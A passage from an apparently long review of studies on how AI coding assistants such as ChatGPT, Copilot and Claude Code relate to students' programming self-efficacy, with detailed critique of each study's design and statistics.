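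Students answered both sets of items in the last session, so they are less likely to have rated the plain items about R with ChatGPT in mind.

### Large gains in confidence with the tool

Two studies from 2026 report much bigger changes. *Agentic Education* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested a course that teaches people to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent itself teaches the course, leading the learner through ten modules while they build a real project together. The 27 participants were professional software engineers at one company, not novices, although nine called themselves beginners with Claude Code. Their average score rose from 2.97 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, and 26 of the 27 improved.

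All ten items concern working with the tool. Four are about being able to explain or understand something, such as what a "hook" is (an action that runs automatically at a set point in the workflow). Others are about being able to set up a hook or get the agent back on track. One item is about completing a change "without step-by-step help", but the engineer still uses Claude Code, so the excluded help is presumably a tutorial or a colleague. The questionnaire therefore measures AI self-efficacy and would not detect a change during the course in engineers' confidence in writing code alone.

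The effect sizes also make the gains look larger than the scores do. The largest, *d* = 2.79, is for the item on setting up a hook, where the average rose from 1.96 to 3.04. A 3 on this scale means "neither agree nor disagree", so after the course engineers were, on average, still neutral about being able to do it. The effect size is so large because Naboulsi divided the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes, and nearly everyone's score changed by about the same amount.

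The analysis behind the overall result also apparently treated each answer as if it came from a different person, which exaggerates how certain that result is. When *d* is calculated as it is in this paper, *t* (the statistic behind the *p*-value) equals *d* times the square root of the number of people. The paper gives *t* = 22.20 and *d* = 1.35, which implies about 270 people, but there were only 27, each answering ten items. The ten separate tests use the right number and are all significant, so there is little doubt that the engineers' answers rose.

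The other study, *From Domain Understanding to Design Readiness* (Wlodarski, 2026), took place in a master's course on functional programming at Carnegie Mellon's Silicon Valley campus. 29 students were given a ChatGPT tutor built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and loaded with course materials. For two weeks they used it to learn the basics of cryptocurrency trading and of domain-driven design, a method of modelling software around the concepts of the business it serves. Of these students, 22 or 23 answered three self-efficacy items both before and after.

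| Item, in short | About using AI? | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| I can use generative AI to obtain domain knowledge | Yes | 1.03 |
| I can use generative AI to apply domain-driven design in a team project | Yes | 0.82 |
| I can design a domain-driven model for real business needs | No | 1.44 |

Scores rose most on the item that doesn't mention AI. Wlodarski attributes this to hands-on project work and does not count it as evidence for the tutor. Project work could also explain much of the rise on the other two items. Students answered the first questionnaire in the first week of the term and the second in the last week of classes. In between, they spent only two weeks with the tutor and also had lectures, workshops, a compulsory module on using AI, and three further two-week project stages. None of the three items is about writing or debugging code, so the study provides little evidence about programming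 self-efficacy.

### What else can move the second score

Practice is the most obvious of the other influences in these studies, since confidence also tends to rise in courses without a chatbot. Tran and colleagues could measure this in their study of a prompting lesson because they had a control group. Confidence in prompting rose by 2.19 points out of 10 in the control group and by 3.54 points in the group that got the new lesson, a difference of 1.35 points. Without the control group, they might well have credited the entire 3.54-point rise to the lesson.

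Task difficulty can raise or lower the score. A student who rates her confidence before a session has to guess what the tasks will be like. When she rates it again, she has just done three of them, and her answer partly reflects whether they were harder than she expected. In Houston, easier tasks might have left P13 with three correct programs and a higher score, even with the same assistant used in the same way.

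Then there is regression to the mean, the drift of unusually low or high scores back towards the average, which probably accounted for part of the low scorers' gains in the algorithms course. If the scores have the same average and spread on both occasions, and *r* is the correlation between the two, then

expected second score = class average + *r* × (first score − class average)

Suppose a class averages 3.5, *r* is .7, and a teacher invites the least confident students, who average 2.5, to a workshop with an AI assistant. Their expected second score is 3.5 + .7 × (−1), or 2.8, so they appear to gain 0.3 points even if the workshop has no effect. None of the studies here recruited students for their low confidence, so regression to the mean is a smaller problem for their overall averages than for any comparison between students who started low and those who started high. It also can't explain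 the change in P9, whose score started low and fell further.

The effect of respondents' wish to please is harder to estimate. The engineers in the Claude Code study knew that the man running it had designed the course. Naboulsi acknowledges that this could have affected their answers, though the surveys were anonymous. In the master's course, the instructor ran the study, and the work with the tutor was compulsory and counted towards the grade. One learning objective in the syllabus was to use generative AI "to obtain domain knowledge" and to apply domain-driven design properly on a collaborative project. Two of the three self-efficacy items repeat that objective almost word for word, so a student who disagreed with them at the end of term would have been telling the instructor that the course had failed to meet it.

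A before-and-after comparison includes only people who answer both questionnaires, so the Münster comparison leaves out 34 of the 91 students. If students who had given up on R were less likely to fill in the last questionnaire, the remaining 57 would give too positive a picture of the whole class.

### When confidence fell without any tool

An experiment on debugging shows what a comparison group adds, although its tools were not AI assistants. For *Exploring the Relationship between Debugging Self-Efficacy and CASE Tools for Novice Troubleshooting*, Gilbert, McDonald and Scott (2024) recruited 66 Falmouth University students who were halfway through CS1 and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group used ReSharper, a professional plug-in that analyses code and suggests improvements, another used a simplified plug-in that the team had built for beginners, and the third had no extra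 tool. The students had up to an hour for four small C# tasks, such as reversing a string. Before and after the tasks, they rated four statements about debugging and solving simple programming problems.

Confidence fell by 0.66 standard deviations in the group using ReSharper, a significant drop, and by 0.36 in the group without any tool. An hour of debugging can apparently be discouraging on its own, so only the remaining difference of 0.30 could be due to ReSharper. If the researchers had tested only the ReSharper group, they would very likely have blamed the tool for the whole drop. In the group with the simplified plug-in, confidence rose by 0.28, which was not significant.

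The fall without a tool was not significant either (*p* = .198), although the abstract reports it as a decrease. The groups may also have been smaller than the paper states. The average changes, standard deviations and *t*-values fit groups of 12, 7 and 5 students, a total of 24 instead of 66, and the analysis comparing the groups also fits 24. If only five students worked without a tool, another five could have had a quite different average. The experiment is therefore useful as a warning about one-group designs, but it is weak evidence of how much an hour of debugging lowers confidence.

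Gilbert and colleagues also conclude, without support from their figures, that a professional tool can be "worse than using no tool at all". After adjustment for where students started, the ReSharper group ended at −0.52 and the group without a tool at −0.34, a gap of 0.18, which is smaller than the margin of error on either number. The researchers seem to have relied on confidence falling significantly in one group and not in the other, but that can happen even when the change is about the same size in both.

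A control group is not enough if researchers analyse each group separately. *How Far Are We?* (2023), an early study of students doing software engineering tasks with or without ChatGPT, found no significant change in total self-efficacy in the group that used ChatGPT (*p* = .214) or in the group that did not (*p* = .7). To find out whether ChatGPT made a difference, researchers have to compare the two groups' changes directly.

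## Course-long surveys: who uses AI, and how confident they are

Over a whole course, students decide for themselves how often to use an AI assistant and what to use it for. Researchers can compare the confidence of frequent and occasional users, which partly makes up for the lack of a group that doesn't use AI. But students who use a chatbot on every assignment may well have differed from their classmates before the course began.

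### Forty students in the spring of 2023

Margulieux and colleagues followed a CS1 course at Towson University in Maryland from January to May 2023. ChatGPT had been out for about two months when the course started, and students were encouraged to use any AI tools they liked. For each of six assignments, students reported when they had used AI (before attempting a solution, before completing it, after completing it, or not at all) and what they had used it for. They also filled in the Steinhorst self-efficacy scale at the start and end of the semester. Of 54 participants, 40 gave answers complete enough to analyze, and about half of those 40 were in their first year.

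Most students had used AI on either one or two of the six assignments or at least five, and few were in between. The researchers therefore sorted them into low, medium and high users. High users also tended to start using AI before they had a working solution.

| AI use | Students | Self-efficacy at start | Self-efficacy at end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 3.31 | 4.25 | 0.94 |
| Medium | 8 | 3.03 | 3.77 | 0.74 |
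| High | 19 | 2.77 | 3.35 | 0.58 |

Confidence rose in every group. The researchers tested the pattern with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between averages with the ordinary variation between individuals. The ratio of the two is called *F*, and chance alone would typically produce a value near 1. The rise over the semester was statistically significant (*F* = 40.60, *p* < .01), as was the difference between levels of use (*F* = 6.10, *p* = .01). The groups did not differ significantly in how much confidence they gained (interaction *F* = 1.01, *p* = .37).

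The paper's group sizes add up to 39, not 40, and its text describes a 7-point scale while its results table gives a range of 1 to 5. The scale matters because the high users' final score of 3.35 is slightly above neutral on a 5-point scale but well below neutral on a 7-point one. The comparison between groups holds either way, provided everyone answered on the same scale.

In the Towson study, heavy AI users were less confident than light users, but their average confidence rose by 0.58. *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026) nevertheless cites the study, along with another work, for the claim that students who use AI early and often "report decreased confidence in their own abilities".

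### Did the heavy users fall behind?

The confidence gap between low and high AI users grew from 0.54 points in January to 0.90 in May. Margulieux and colleagues found no significant interaction between AI use and time, which they take to suggest that everyone's confidence rose at about the same rate. Because the groups were so small, the lack of a significant interaction is weak evidence for that.

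The published averages and *F*-value make it possible to work out roughly how much individual students' gains varied, which is a standard deviation of about 0.69. The margin of error on the difference between the low and high users' gains is then

2.03 × 0.69 × √(1/12 + 1/19) ≈ 0.52

where 2.03 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with this many students. The observed difference in gains was 0.36, so the interval runs from −0.16 to 0.88. The heavy users may have gained slightly more than the light users, or nearly a whole point less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.36, the researchers would have needed nearly 60 students in each group.

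If the scores did run from 1 to 5, the light users also finished close to the top of the scale. Some of them may have had no higher option to choose, in which case the table understates how far they pulled ahead.

More than half of the final gap already existed at the start, though, before students had used AI for any assignments. Some may have used it elsewhere, and the researchers did not ask about earlier experience with AI tools. But two months with ChatGPT is a short time to produce a half-point difference.

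### Grades and fear of failure

Students who used AI less, or later, also got better final grades. The correlations differed by type of use, and their order might surprise a teacher worried about copying.

| What students used AI for | Correlation with final grade |
|---|---|
| Solving one part of the problem | −.37 |
| Writing code faster | −.45 |
| Solving two or more parts | −.54 |
| Understanding the problem | −.57 |
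| Getting code explained | −.59 |

Lower grades were most strongly linked to asking AI what the problem or the code means, which is what a struggling student would ask a tutor. If AI mainly harmed grades by doing students' work for them, the strongest links should be with using it to solve parts of the problem. The differences between these correlations are small for a sample of 40, so the order is only suggestive, but it fits another finding. Students with higher college grades before the course also asked for fewer explanations of code (*r* = −.61). Margulieux and colleagues conclude that the link between AI use and grades most likely reflects such prior differences.

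Fear of failure, measured with a separate questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, followed a similar pattern. High users averaged 3.84 at both the start and the end of the semester, so there is no sign that using AI made them less afraid. Low users went from 3.17 to 3.07, which was not a significant change. Fear of failure did not correlate with self-efficacy, so it is apparently a separate reason for turning to AI. Even a fairly confident student might check everything with a chatbot for fear of a bad mark.

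### Use, confidence and midterms in a second course

*Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (Padiyath, Viramontes Vargas and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study than the one at Towson, carried out in autumn 2023 in an intermediate Python course at the University of Michigan. The course's 203 students had all passed an introductory programming course, so they were just past the novice stage. The university gave them free access to several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They could use AI to explain or debug code if they declared it, but their teachers discouraged them from generating whole answers. They took both midterm exams without AI.

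In the third week, 158 students answered 20 seven-point items adapted from the Steinhorst scale. Those who had declared AI use in the first two homework assignments scored 0.49 points lower than those who hadn't (*p* = .009), in a regression that held the student's main subject constant. The difference between subjects was much larger, with information science students scoring 1.41 points below computer science students with the same AI use.

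Students who declared AI use also did slightly worse on the first midterm, even after the researchers controlled for subject and self-efficacy (standardised coefficient −.13, *p* = .046). By the second midterm, the link had almost disappeared (−.03, *p* = .67). Padiyath and colleagues suggest that some students noticed they were relying on AI too much and changed their habits. One student described in an interview realising this while using ChatGPT to prepare for an exam. Among the 77 students who scored below average on the first midterm, declared use also fell before the second.

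That explanation is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. The two coefficients differ by about 0.10, which is roughly what chance alone could produce. The researchers also don't report whether students with above-average scores cut back in the same way.

At the end of the course, 158 students answered an anonymous survey with five self-efficacy items on a 5-point scale. By then, their confidence was not significantly related to how much they reported using AI. But students who had ever felt over-reliant on AI scored 0.40 points lower than those who had not, with subject and amount of use held constant (*p* = .006). In the same regression, students who used AI more were slightly more confident (*p* = .043).

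Students judged for themselves whether they were "over-reliant", which seems to mean handing over work they were meant to learn from, rather than accepting wrong answers. Those who used AI to get usable code, or to avoid asking people for help, were more likely to report over-reliance. Using AI for debugging or to explain concepts had no significant link with it. The researchers also list generating entire solutions as a significant predictor, but the 95% interval they give for it includes the value for no effect.

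Feeling over-reliant and lacking confidence are nearly the same thing, so the link between them is hard to interpret. One information science student said in an interview that a coding test "without access to ChatGPT" would make her "freak out". She could have expressed the same worry by ticking "over-reliant" or by giving herself a low self-efficacy score. The final survey was also anonymous and used different items, so the researchers could not calculate how much any student's confidence had changed since week three.

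### When nearly everyone uses AI

By 2025 and 2026, surveys had few non-users left to compare with users. In *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs* (Lepp, 2026), 76% of 187 respondents in a four-week online course for beginners in Estonia had used AI, as had 82% of 182 respondents in an eight-week one. The learners were mostly adults in their thirties and forties. In the shorter course, 77% of those without programming experience and 70% of those with experience used AI. In the longer one, the figures were 80% and 85%. Neither difference was significant, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they used AI.

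This counts against the idea that the least prepared students are the ones who use AI. It doesn't directly test the Towson result, however, because Lepp did not measure self-efficacy, and people who choose an online course may use AI for different reasons than students who need a grade.

*Patterns of Learner–AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (Lepp, 2026) groups 210 first-year students at the University of Tartu by how often they used AI to generate code, find errors and get explanations. The students were surveyed in a second programming course, which teaches object-oriented programming in Java. The 37 students who often used AI for all three purposes found the homework harder and rated their understanding lower than other students did. Another 32 used AI a lot for errors and explanations but little for generating code. No two groups differed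 significantly on tests taken without AI.

As at Towson, the heaviest users thought less of their own abilities, although self-rated understanding is not quite self-efficacy. Lepp asked about use and understanding in a single survey in week 11, so the answers cannot show which came first.

Such answers may conceal a dependence on AI. When Tran and colleagues interviewed 13 MATLAB students in late 2025, five described confidence that seemed to depend on having AI available. One rated his skills at eight and said they would drop to six without it. Another, a first-time programmer, said she would probably fail without AI, but she also thought she was more likely to succeed working alone because she would be using her own knowledge. The researchers see a possible feedback loop in which using AI erodes a student's ability to work alone, which makes further use feel necessary.

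The students also talked about motivation. Eight said they felt less accomplished after using AI, as Bandura's theory would predict if they were giving the tool some of the credit. Six questioned whether an hour of effort was worth it when a chatbot could finish the assignment in minutes. One, who otherwise found coding exciting, called this "kind of demoralizing". Students can become discouraged like this without using AI themselves, so a survey that only counts use will miss it.

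These interviews are good evidence that such experiences exist, but not of how common they are. The students volunteered in return for extra credit, and the interviewer showed them a one-minute video of AI writing code before asking about their motivation. The video may have led some to dwell on what AI could do. Other students said their confidence would hold up well without AI.

### Two groups of advanced students

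Two studies from late 2026 suggest that even students close to graduation may not always be skilled enough to use AI without losing confidence, though neither measured how confidence changed.

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 senior students at the University of Victoria in Canada. In teams of four or five, the students spent a semester designing and building a web application, and were encouraged to use tools such as GitHub Copilot and Google Gemini. At the start, almost all reported high confidence in programming on items adapted from the 1998 scale, but 20 of the 43 had no experience of web development. The students' confidence was in programming generally, and some found that it did not carry over to the unfamiliar languages and tools the project required.

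In focus groups, students described relying on AI to get started and then getting stuck in code they didn't understand. They asked AI to fix the errors, which left them with more code they couldn't follow. One student said that nobody on the team felt they knew more than the AI, so they saw no reason not to trust it. Several said they felt ashamed or disconnected from the work.

Other students became less reliant on AI as they learned the material. One used it less in the second half of the project because of feeling "slightly more confident" with the basics of TypeScript, the project's main language. Another team let AI write its project with little checking, and the project failed badly. The team then spent three hours watching tutorials on its framework and used AI more cautiously afterwards.

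The closed survey questions showed little of this. After each half of the project, nearly everyone agreed that AI saved time or helped the team reach its goals. The only hint of trouble was that 15 of 37 respondents after the first half, and 14 of 38 after the second, disagreed that it had helped them learn software architecture. The researchers did not repeat the self-efficacy questionnaire at the end, so they cannot say whether the students who felt ashamed had also lost confidence in their programming. They also chose not to count how many students had each experience. The focus groups covered eight of the 16 teams and left out teams with serious internal conflict.

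The other study, *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026), surveyed 33 students at the Federal University of Pará in Brazil. Most were in their final year, and all had just completed an assignment that required them to use coding agents. Working in pairs, they had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines. Claude Code was the most common agent.

Respondents' average programming self-efficacy was 3.18 out of 5. Of these respondents, 55% did not believe they could debug an error without help, and 52% did not believe they could write tests. They were more confident about directing an agent than checking its work. While 61% thought they could write instructions that got the result they wanted, only 36% thought they could judge whether the resulting code was correct.

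The survey has no earlier measurement to compare with the 55%, so it can't show whether agents lowered students' confidence. Some of the students had already been using AI for years, and 70% used it for programming at least daily before the assignment. The timing of the survey may also have lowered their answers. Students had typically read about 30% of the generated code before committing it, and a student who has just handed in thousands of unread lines may picture an error somewhere in them. The survey item also doesn't define what counts as help.

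Students with higher programming self-efficacy felt more strongly that the code was theirs (a rank correlation of .57) and reported knowing it better (.60). The share of a team's commits (saved sets of changes) that came from agents had no significant correlation with either. Pinto and colleagues note that this share is the same for both members of a pair, and that almost every team delegated most of its code, so the share varied too little for a correlation to be easily detected. The stronger correlations are between answers on the same questionnaire, so a student's low mood could have lowered all of their ratings. With 33 participants, the study cannot show whether confident students take more care to understand an agent's code or whether understanding it makes them confident.

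### Which comes first?

The link between heavy use and low confidence has three main possible explanations. Less confident students may turn to AI more. Using AI may hold confidence down, for example because students credit it for their successes. Or weak preparation may cause both, by making students doubt themselves and making the exercises too hard to do alone.

The third explanation can produce a sizeable gap even if AI has no effect on confidence. In a hypothetical class of 100, 50 well-prepared students have an average confidence of 4.0 and 50 poorly prepared students have an average of 3.0. If 10 of the first group and 40 of the second are heavy AI users, heavy users average (10 × 4.0 + 40 × 3.0) / 50, or 3.2, and light users average 3.8. The gap of 0.6 is close to the one at Towson in January.

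At Towson, the confidence gap came before the AI use that the researchers recorded, which favours the first and third explanations for most of the final difference. The interval around the 0.36 is too wide to show whether heavy use then slowed the growth of confidence. In Michigan, students rated their confidence only after using AI on two assignments. Holding their subject constant removes some differences in preparation, but students taking the same subject can still have very different backgrounds.

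To separate the explanations, researchers would need to measure both things several times and link each student's answers. They could then estimate two equations:

later confidence = *a* + *b* × earlier confidence + *c* × earlier AI use

later AI use = *d* + *e* × earlier AI use + *f* × earlier confidence

A negative *c* would suggest that AI use lowers confidence, and a negative *f* that low confidence leads to AI use. Both could be negative, as in the feedback loop that Tran and colleagues describe. Adding the score from a programming test taken without AI at the start would show how much of each link is due to preparation. A better analysis would test whether a student who uses AI more than usual in one fortnight is less confident than usual in the next. This compares each student with herself, which removes the effect of anything about her that stays the same all semester. Margulieux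 and colleagues had six reports of use from most students but only two measurements of confidence, too few for this analysis.

The closest thing to such data comes from a mathematics course. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied 153 students learning to write proofs at Carnegie Mellon University. They measured self-efficacy after the first midterm, logged messages to a GPT-4o chatbot between the second and third, and compared these with scores on the third, which students took without AI. In the logs, which don't depend on students' memory or honesty, less confident students used the chatbot more. Each additional 100 messages was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the exam. Students one point lower in self-efficacy scored an estimated 0.62 points lower through their greater chatbot use, which corresponds to about 20 extra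 messages.

This supports the idea that low confidence comes before heavy use, at least in mathematics. But the link between use and exam scores could still reflect students who were falling behind and so asked for more help. Chen and colleagues controlled for earlier exam scores, but those cannot capture difficulties that began afterwards. They randomised when students got access to the chatbot, and found no significant difference on the next exam between those with early and later access. They did not randomise how much students used it, and they did not measure self-efficacy again later, so they cannot show whether using it changed students' confidence. Testing that directly requires an experiment that assigns students to work with or without an assistant and measures their confidence before and after.

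### Support or over-reliance?

Even if weaker students turn to AI sooner, teachers still have to decide whether that is a good thing. Margulieux and colleagues suggest that fears of over-reliance may be overblown, because at least some students used AI to support their own problem-solving. They also suggest that, with proper guidance, AI could help students who are less prepared and less confident. A student who is too embarrassed to ask a teaching assistant what a loop does may well ask a chatbot. The strong link between low grades and requests for explanations fits this optimistic view, as does the rise in confidence among heavy users.

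Padiyath and colleagues are more worried. Their less experienced interviewees described copying code, following the steps ChatGPT gave them, and then finding that they couldn't manage alone. If students like these start early because they are struggling, they may skip the practice that would have helped them catch up. The Towson figures don't rule this out, since on average half of the students used AI to solve two or more parts of an assignment.

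If early AI use works as support, students should need less of it over time and the gap in confidence should narrow. At Towson, fewer students used AI to understand the problem as the semester went on, which fits that expectation. But nearly all students kept roughly the same level of use relative to their classmates, and the gap in confidence did not narrow.

The kind of help may matter more than when it starts. In the mathematics course, students could use a second tool that gave feedback only after they submitted their own proof attempt. Less confident students also used this tool more, but heavier use was not associated with lower exam scores.

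## Experiments in which confidence was an outcome

Randomly assigning students to work with or without an AI assistant puts confident and unsure students in both groups, so a gap in confidence at the end can't come from who chose to use AI. This self-selection was the main difficulty with the course-long surveys. The gap can still come from other differences between the groups, such as what the students without AI did instead, or what help each group imagined having when they rated their confidence.

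### Two early results

In *The effect of generative artificial intelligence (AI)-based tool use*, Yilmaz and Karaoglan Yilmaz (2023) randomly assigned 45 undergraduates in a programming course to a group of 21 who used ChatGPT during weekly programming practice or a group of 24 who did not. All the students answered questionnaires on programming self-efficacy, motivation and computational thinking (setting out a problem so that a computer can solve it) at the beginning and end of the experiment. The ChatGPT group scored significantly higher on all three at the end.

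With groups this small, a plain comparison of final scores reaches significance only if the averages differ by about 0.6 standard deviations, or somewhat less if researchers adjust for starting scores. An experiment this size would usually miss a true effect of 0.3, and if it did detect one, chance would have inflated the estimate. The result is therefore decent evidence that something raised the ChatGPT group's answers, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the increase.

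Part of the effect may come from how students read the items. After weeks of practice with a chatbot, some of the 21 students in that group may have rated their confidence as if they had the chatbot open, which the other 24 had no reason to do. Random assignment can't remove this problem, because practicing with the chatbot would itself lead students to read the items differently.

A year later, Nicholas Gardella, Raymond Pettit and Sara Riggs got a less encouraging result with GitHub Copilot. According to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Does AI-assisted coding boost novice programmers' skills*, which summarises a talk by Gardella, the participants were 17 undergraduates in an introductory course, most of them first-time programmers. Each student did Python tasks several times with Copilot and several times without it. They did better with Copilot and found the work less demanding. At first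 they felt no more confident, but their confidence rose slightly as they got used to the tool. The Foundation gives no figures for the rise, and with only 17 students it could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear what the students became more confident about. They increasingly attributed their progress to their own growing skill in using Copilot, which is closer to AI self-efficacy than to programming self-efficacy. The Foundation nevertheless reports these results under the heading "more performance and self-efficacy in learning".

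The two results don't necessarily conflict. A student who does some tasks alone and then similar ones with Copilot can see how much Copilot contributes, and Bandura's theory predicts that she will give it some of the credit. Students who use ChatGPT every week don't have that comparison.

A later experiment fits this explanation. Gardella, Prather and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Forgettable*, recruited 22 students at the University of Virginia whose self-efficacy on the Steinhorst scale was typical of the end of CS1. Each spent 20 minutes programming with another student and 20 minutes with Copilot (running GPT-4.1), in varying order. They scored 14 points higher out of 100 with Copilot, a large effect (*g* = 0.99; *g* is a version of *d* corrected for small samples). Yet they graded their own performance with Copilot about a quarter of a step lower (A-minus to A is one step), a difference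 that was not significant. One participant recalled that they "didn't even think about the task" and just pasted it into Copilot.

Gardella and colleagues gave the self-efficacy questionnaire only once, before the tasks, so they couldn't measure whether self-efficacy changed, and a grade for a finished task doesn't measure confidence about the next one. But if students don't credit themselves with what they achieve using Copilot, those achievements are unlikely to raise their self-efficacy much.

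### Confident before the test

*Generative artificial intelligence-supported programming education* (Li, Liu and Dong, 2025) studied 55 physics education students at a Chinese university. All had completed a basic Python course, but none had used Turtle, a Python library for drawing. The researchers used a Python test to form two groups of similar ability, so the assignment was not strictly random. For two hours, both groups taught themselves Turtle from the same task sheet and wrote five practice programs. One group could use only ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), and the other could use other internet resources.

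Students completed an adapted version of the 1998 scale, with answers from 1 to 5, before and after the session. The last column below gives the difference between the groups' final scores as *d*, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Part of the scale | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after | Other resources, before | Other resources, after | Final gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
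| Independence and persistence | 3.80 | 3.99 | 3.72 | 3.80 | 0.3 |
| Self-regulation | 3.56 | 3.61 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 0.8 |
| Complex programming tasks | 2.73 | 3.39 | 2.56 | 2.81 | 0.7 |

Li and colleagues report significantly higher final scores for the ChatGPT group on self-regulation (*p* = .008) and complex tasks (*p* = .014), and conclude that ChatGPT raised self-efficacy. The self-regulation scores in their table contradict that conclusion. The ChatGPT group was already about a quarter of a point ahead before anyone used ChatGPT, and both groups' scores then barely changed. The gap became significant only because students' answers varied less the second time.

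The result for complex tasks is more convincing. Confidence rose by 0.66 points with ChatGPT and by 0.25 with other resources, a difference of 0.41. The researchers compared final scores, not gains, so it is hard to tell whether that difference is significant. It would be significant if students' first and second answers correlated at .7, but would fall just short of significance if they correlated at .5.

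Students gave these answers right after two hours with ChatGPT and before a 40-minute test without outside resources. The ChatGPT group had just done well on the practice programs, scoring 21.1 out of 24 against 17.8 for the other group, but with a lot of help. On average, they wrote code independently 4 times during the session and copied code 13 times, while the other group wrote independently 11 times and copied 6 times. The two groups' total scores on the test that followed did not differ significantly.

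A third questionnaire after that test would have been very informative, because students would have just worked without help, as Bandura recommended. If the ChatGPT group had still been more confident, that would have been much better evidence of a gain in programming self-efficacy. If not, their earlier answers were probably about working with ChatGPT. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students can do better with an assistant but remember less, so scores achieved with one are a weak basis for confidence.

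Confidence seems to depend partly on how well students do on the tasks. In *How Far Are We?*, neither group's total self-efficacy changed significantly, and the students with ChatGPT got no more of their software engineering tasks right than those with traditional resources. Their answers did shift on a few self-efficacy items, in line with how they had done on particular tasks. But doing well was apparently not enough for Gardella's students, who performed far better with Copilot but did not feel more confident at first.

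### A lesson in prompting

Tran and colleagues ran a different kind of experiment, in which all the students used AI and only the teaching differed. The 55 students in the analysis came from a first-year engineering course, and most were not taking a programming course at the time. Each student signed up for one of 15 small sessions, and the researchers randomly assigned a lesson to each session. One 45-minute lesson, on prompting, taught students to describe a function's input, its output and how the input becomes the output. The other taught code tracing, which means working out step by step what a piece of Python does.

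Before and after the lesson, students attempted eight problems. In each, they worked out a rule from example inputs and outputs, then described it in English so that a language model could write the function. Confidence, rated out of 10, rose by 1.35 points more in the prompting group than in the other group, a significant difference (95% interval 0.14 to 2.56, *p* = .029). The number of problems solved rose by 0.76 more in the prompting group (95% interval −0.02 to 1.53, *p* = .056).

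The lesson's effects on confidence and performance were almost the same size. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of students' starting scores gives about 0.54 for confidence and 0.49 for performance. Only the difference in confidence was significant at the .05 level, but the figures don't support the conclusion that the lesson made students more confident without making them better.

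In the control group, though, confidence rose without a matching gain in performance. Students' confidence in prompting rose by 2.19 points without any teaching about prompting, but they solved only 0.11 more problems than before. They had started at 2.6 out of 10, perhaps because they didn't know what prompting a model for code would involve. By the second questionnaire they had tried it on 16 problems, and most of their gain in confidence may have come from learning what the task was like.

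Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the instructor's expectations could have influenced the results, because the first author designed the prompting lesson and taught all the sessions. The prompting group had also practised on problems in the same format as the test. All three confidence items were about using language models, so the trial can't show whether either lesson changed students' confidence in programming without one.

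### What the other students did

In *Learning-by-teaching with ChatGPT* (2024), one group of students learned programming by teaching it to a ChatGPT agent playing the learner, while a comparison group watched online videos. Self-efficacy, measured as part of a questionnaire on how students manage their own learning, was significantly higher in the teaching group (*F* = 37.26, η² = .75). An η² of .75 means that the group students were in accounted for 75% of the variation in their self-efficacy scores.

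An η² of .75, or 75% of the variance explained, would be extraordinary for a questionnaire. In *ChatGPT-enhanced self-regulated learning in programming education*, a seven-week trial with 83 second-year students, the equivalent figure for motivation was about 5%. An *F* of 37.26 also gives an η² of .75 only in a sample of about 15 students, and in a larger sample it would give a smaller η².

Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with AI. One group explained ideas to a chatbot while the other watched videos, and explaining loops to a confused classmate might have raised confidence just as much. To isolate the chatbot's contribution, researchers would need a comparison group that also taught someone.

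An AI group can also have more help than the comparison group. In *The Effects of Integrating Generative AI-Assisted Tools into High School Python Programming*, Chen (2025) studied two first-year classes at a high school in Taiwan, with 67 students in total. For 11 weeks, both classes had the same teacher and lectures, but one also had a programming assistant built on ChatGPT. That class had significantly higher self-efficacy at the end. The result is useful to a teacher deciding whether to add an assistant to lectures, but it doesn't show whether students would have gained as much from a human tutor or a good set of worked examples. Li and colleagues' comparison group could look things up online, so their experiment comes closer to testing whether the help has to come from AI.

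### Students or whole classes

The researcher in Taiwan assigned the two classes at random, but with two classes that amounts to a single coin toss. If one class happened to be livelier, or had a few students who helped everyone else, the effect of that is mixed up with the effect of the assistant. Students who share a classroom influence one another, so each additional student adds less information than an independent one would. Statisticians often express this as an effective sample size:

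effective sample = number of students / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of students per class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. Even if ρ were .05, the 67 students would provide only about as much information as 25 independent ones. In the prompting trial, the researchers also assigned whole sessions, but there were 15 sessions, averaging about four students each. The estimated ρ for prompting self-efficacy was close to zero, so little information was lost.

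In the high-school study, only the students who already knew some programming showed a gain in self-efficacy. Among those with weaker preparation, self-efficacy did not differ significantly between the two classes. This is weak evidence against the hope that an assistant will help unsure beginners most, because the groups were small. Splitting 67 students by class and by preparation leaves about 17 in each group, too few to detect a difference much smaller than 0.7 standard deviations, so the weaker students may have gained something too.

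### One session or a whole term

The clearest gains in programming self-efficacy come from studies in which students used ChatGPT for weeks, while results from Gardella's and Li's shorter experiments are weak or mixed. This pattern is plausible because a longer course gives students more successes to build on. But in the long studies, the AI group also had help that the other group lacked, and students had more time to get used to thinking of programming as something they do with a chatbot. Both could widen the gap in questionnaire scores even if students' confidence in working alone didn't change.

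Novelty could also have the opposite effect, producing gains that fade with the excitement. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, raise this possibility for students' motivation and call for longer studies. Being chosen to use ChatGPT in class may have been exciting in early 2023, but that is less likely now. All 22 students in the pair programming experiment had used a chatbot before, and 17 had used Copilot or a similar tool. For students like these, working without AI is the unusual condition. Having to give up their usual tools may lower the comparison group's confidence, which would make the AI group look better even if its own confidence had not changed.

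None of these experiments tested whether an unrestricted chatbot affects self-efficacy differently from a tool that gives hints and withholds solutions. Bandura's theory suggests that it should, since a student who gets a hint and then writes the code has more reason to credit herself. A test would need at least three groups (no AI, an unrestricted chatbot, and a hint-only tool) to separate the effect of having AI from the effect of the guidance.

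### Pooled results

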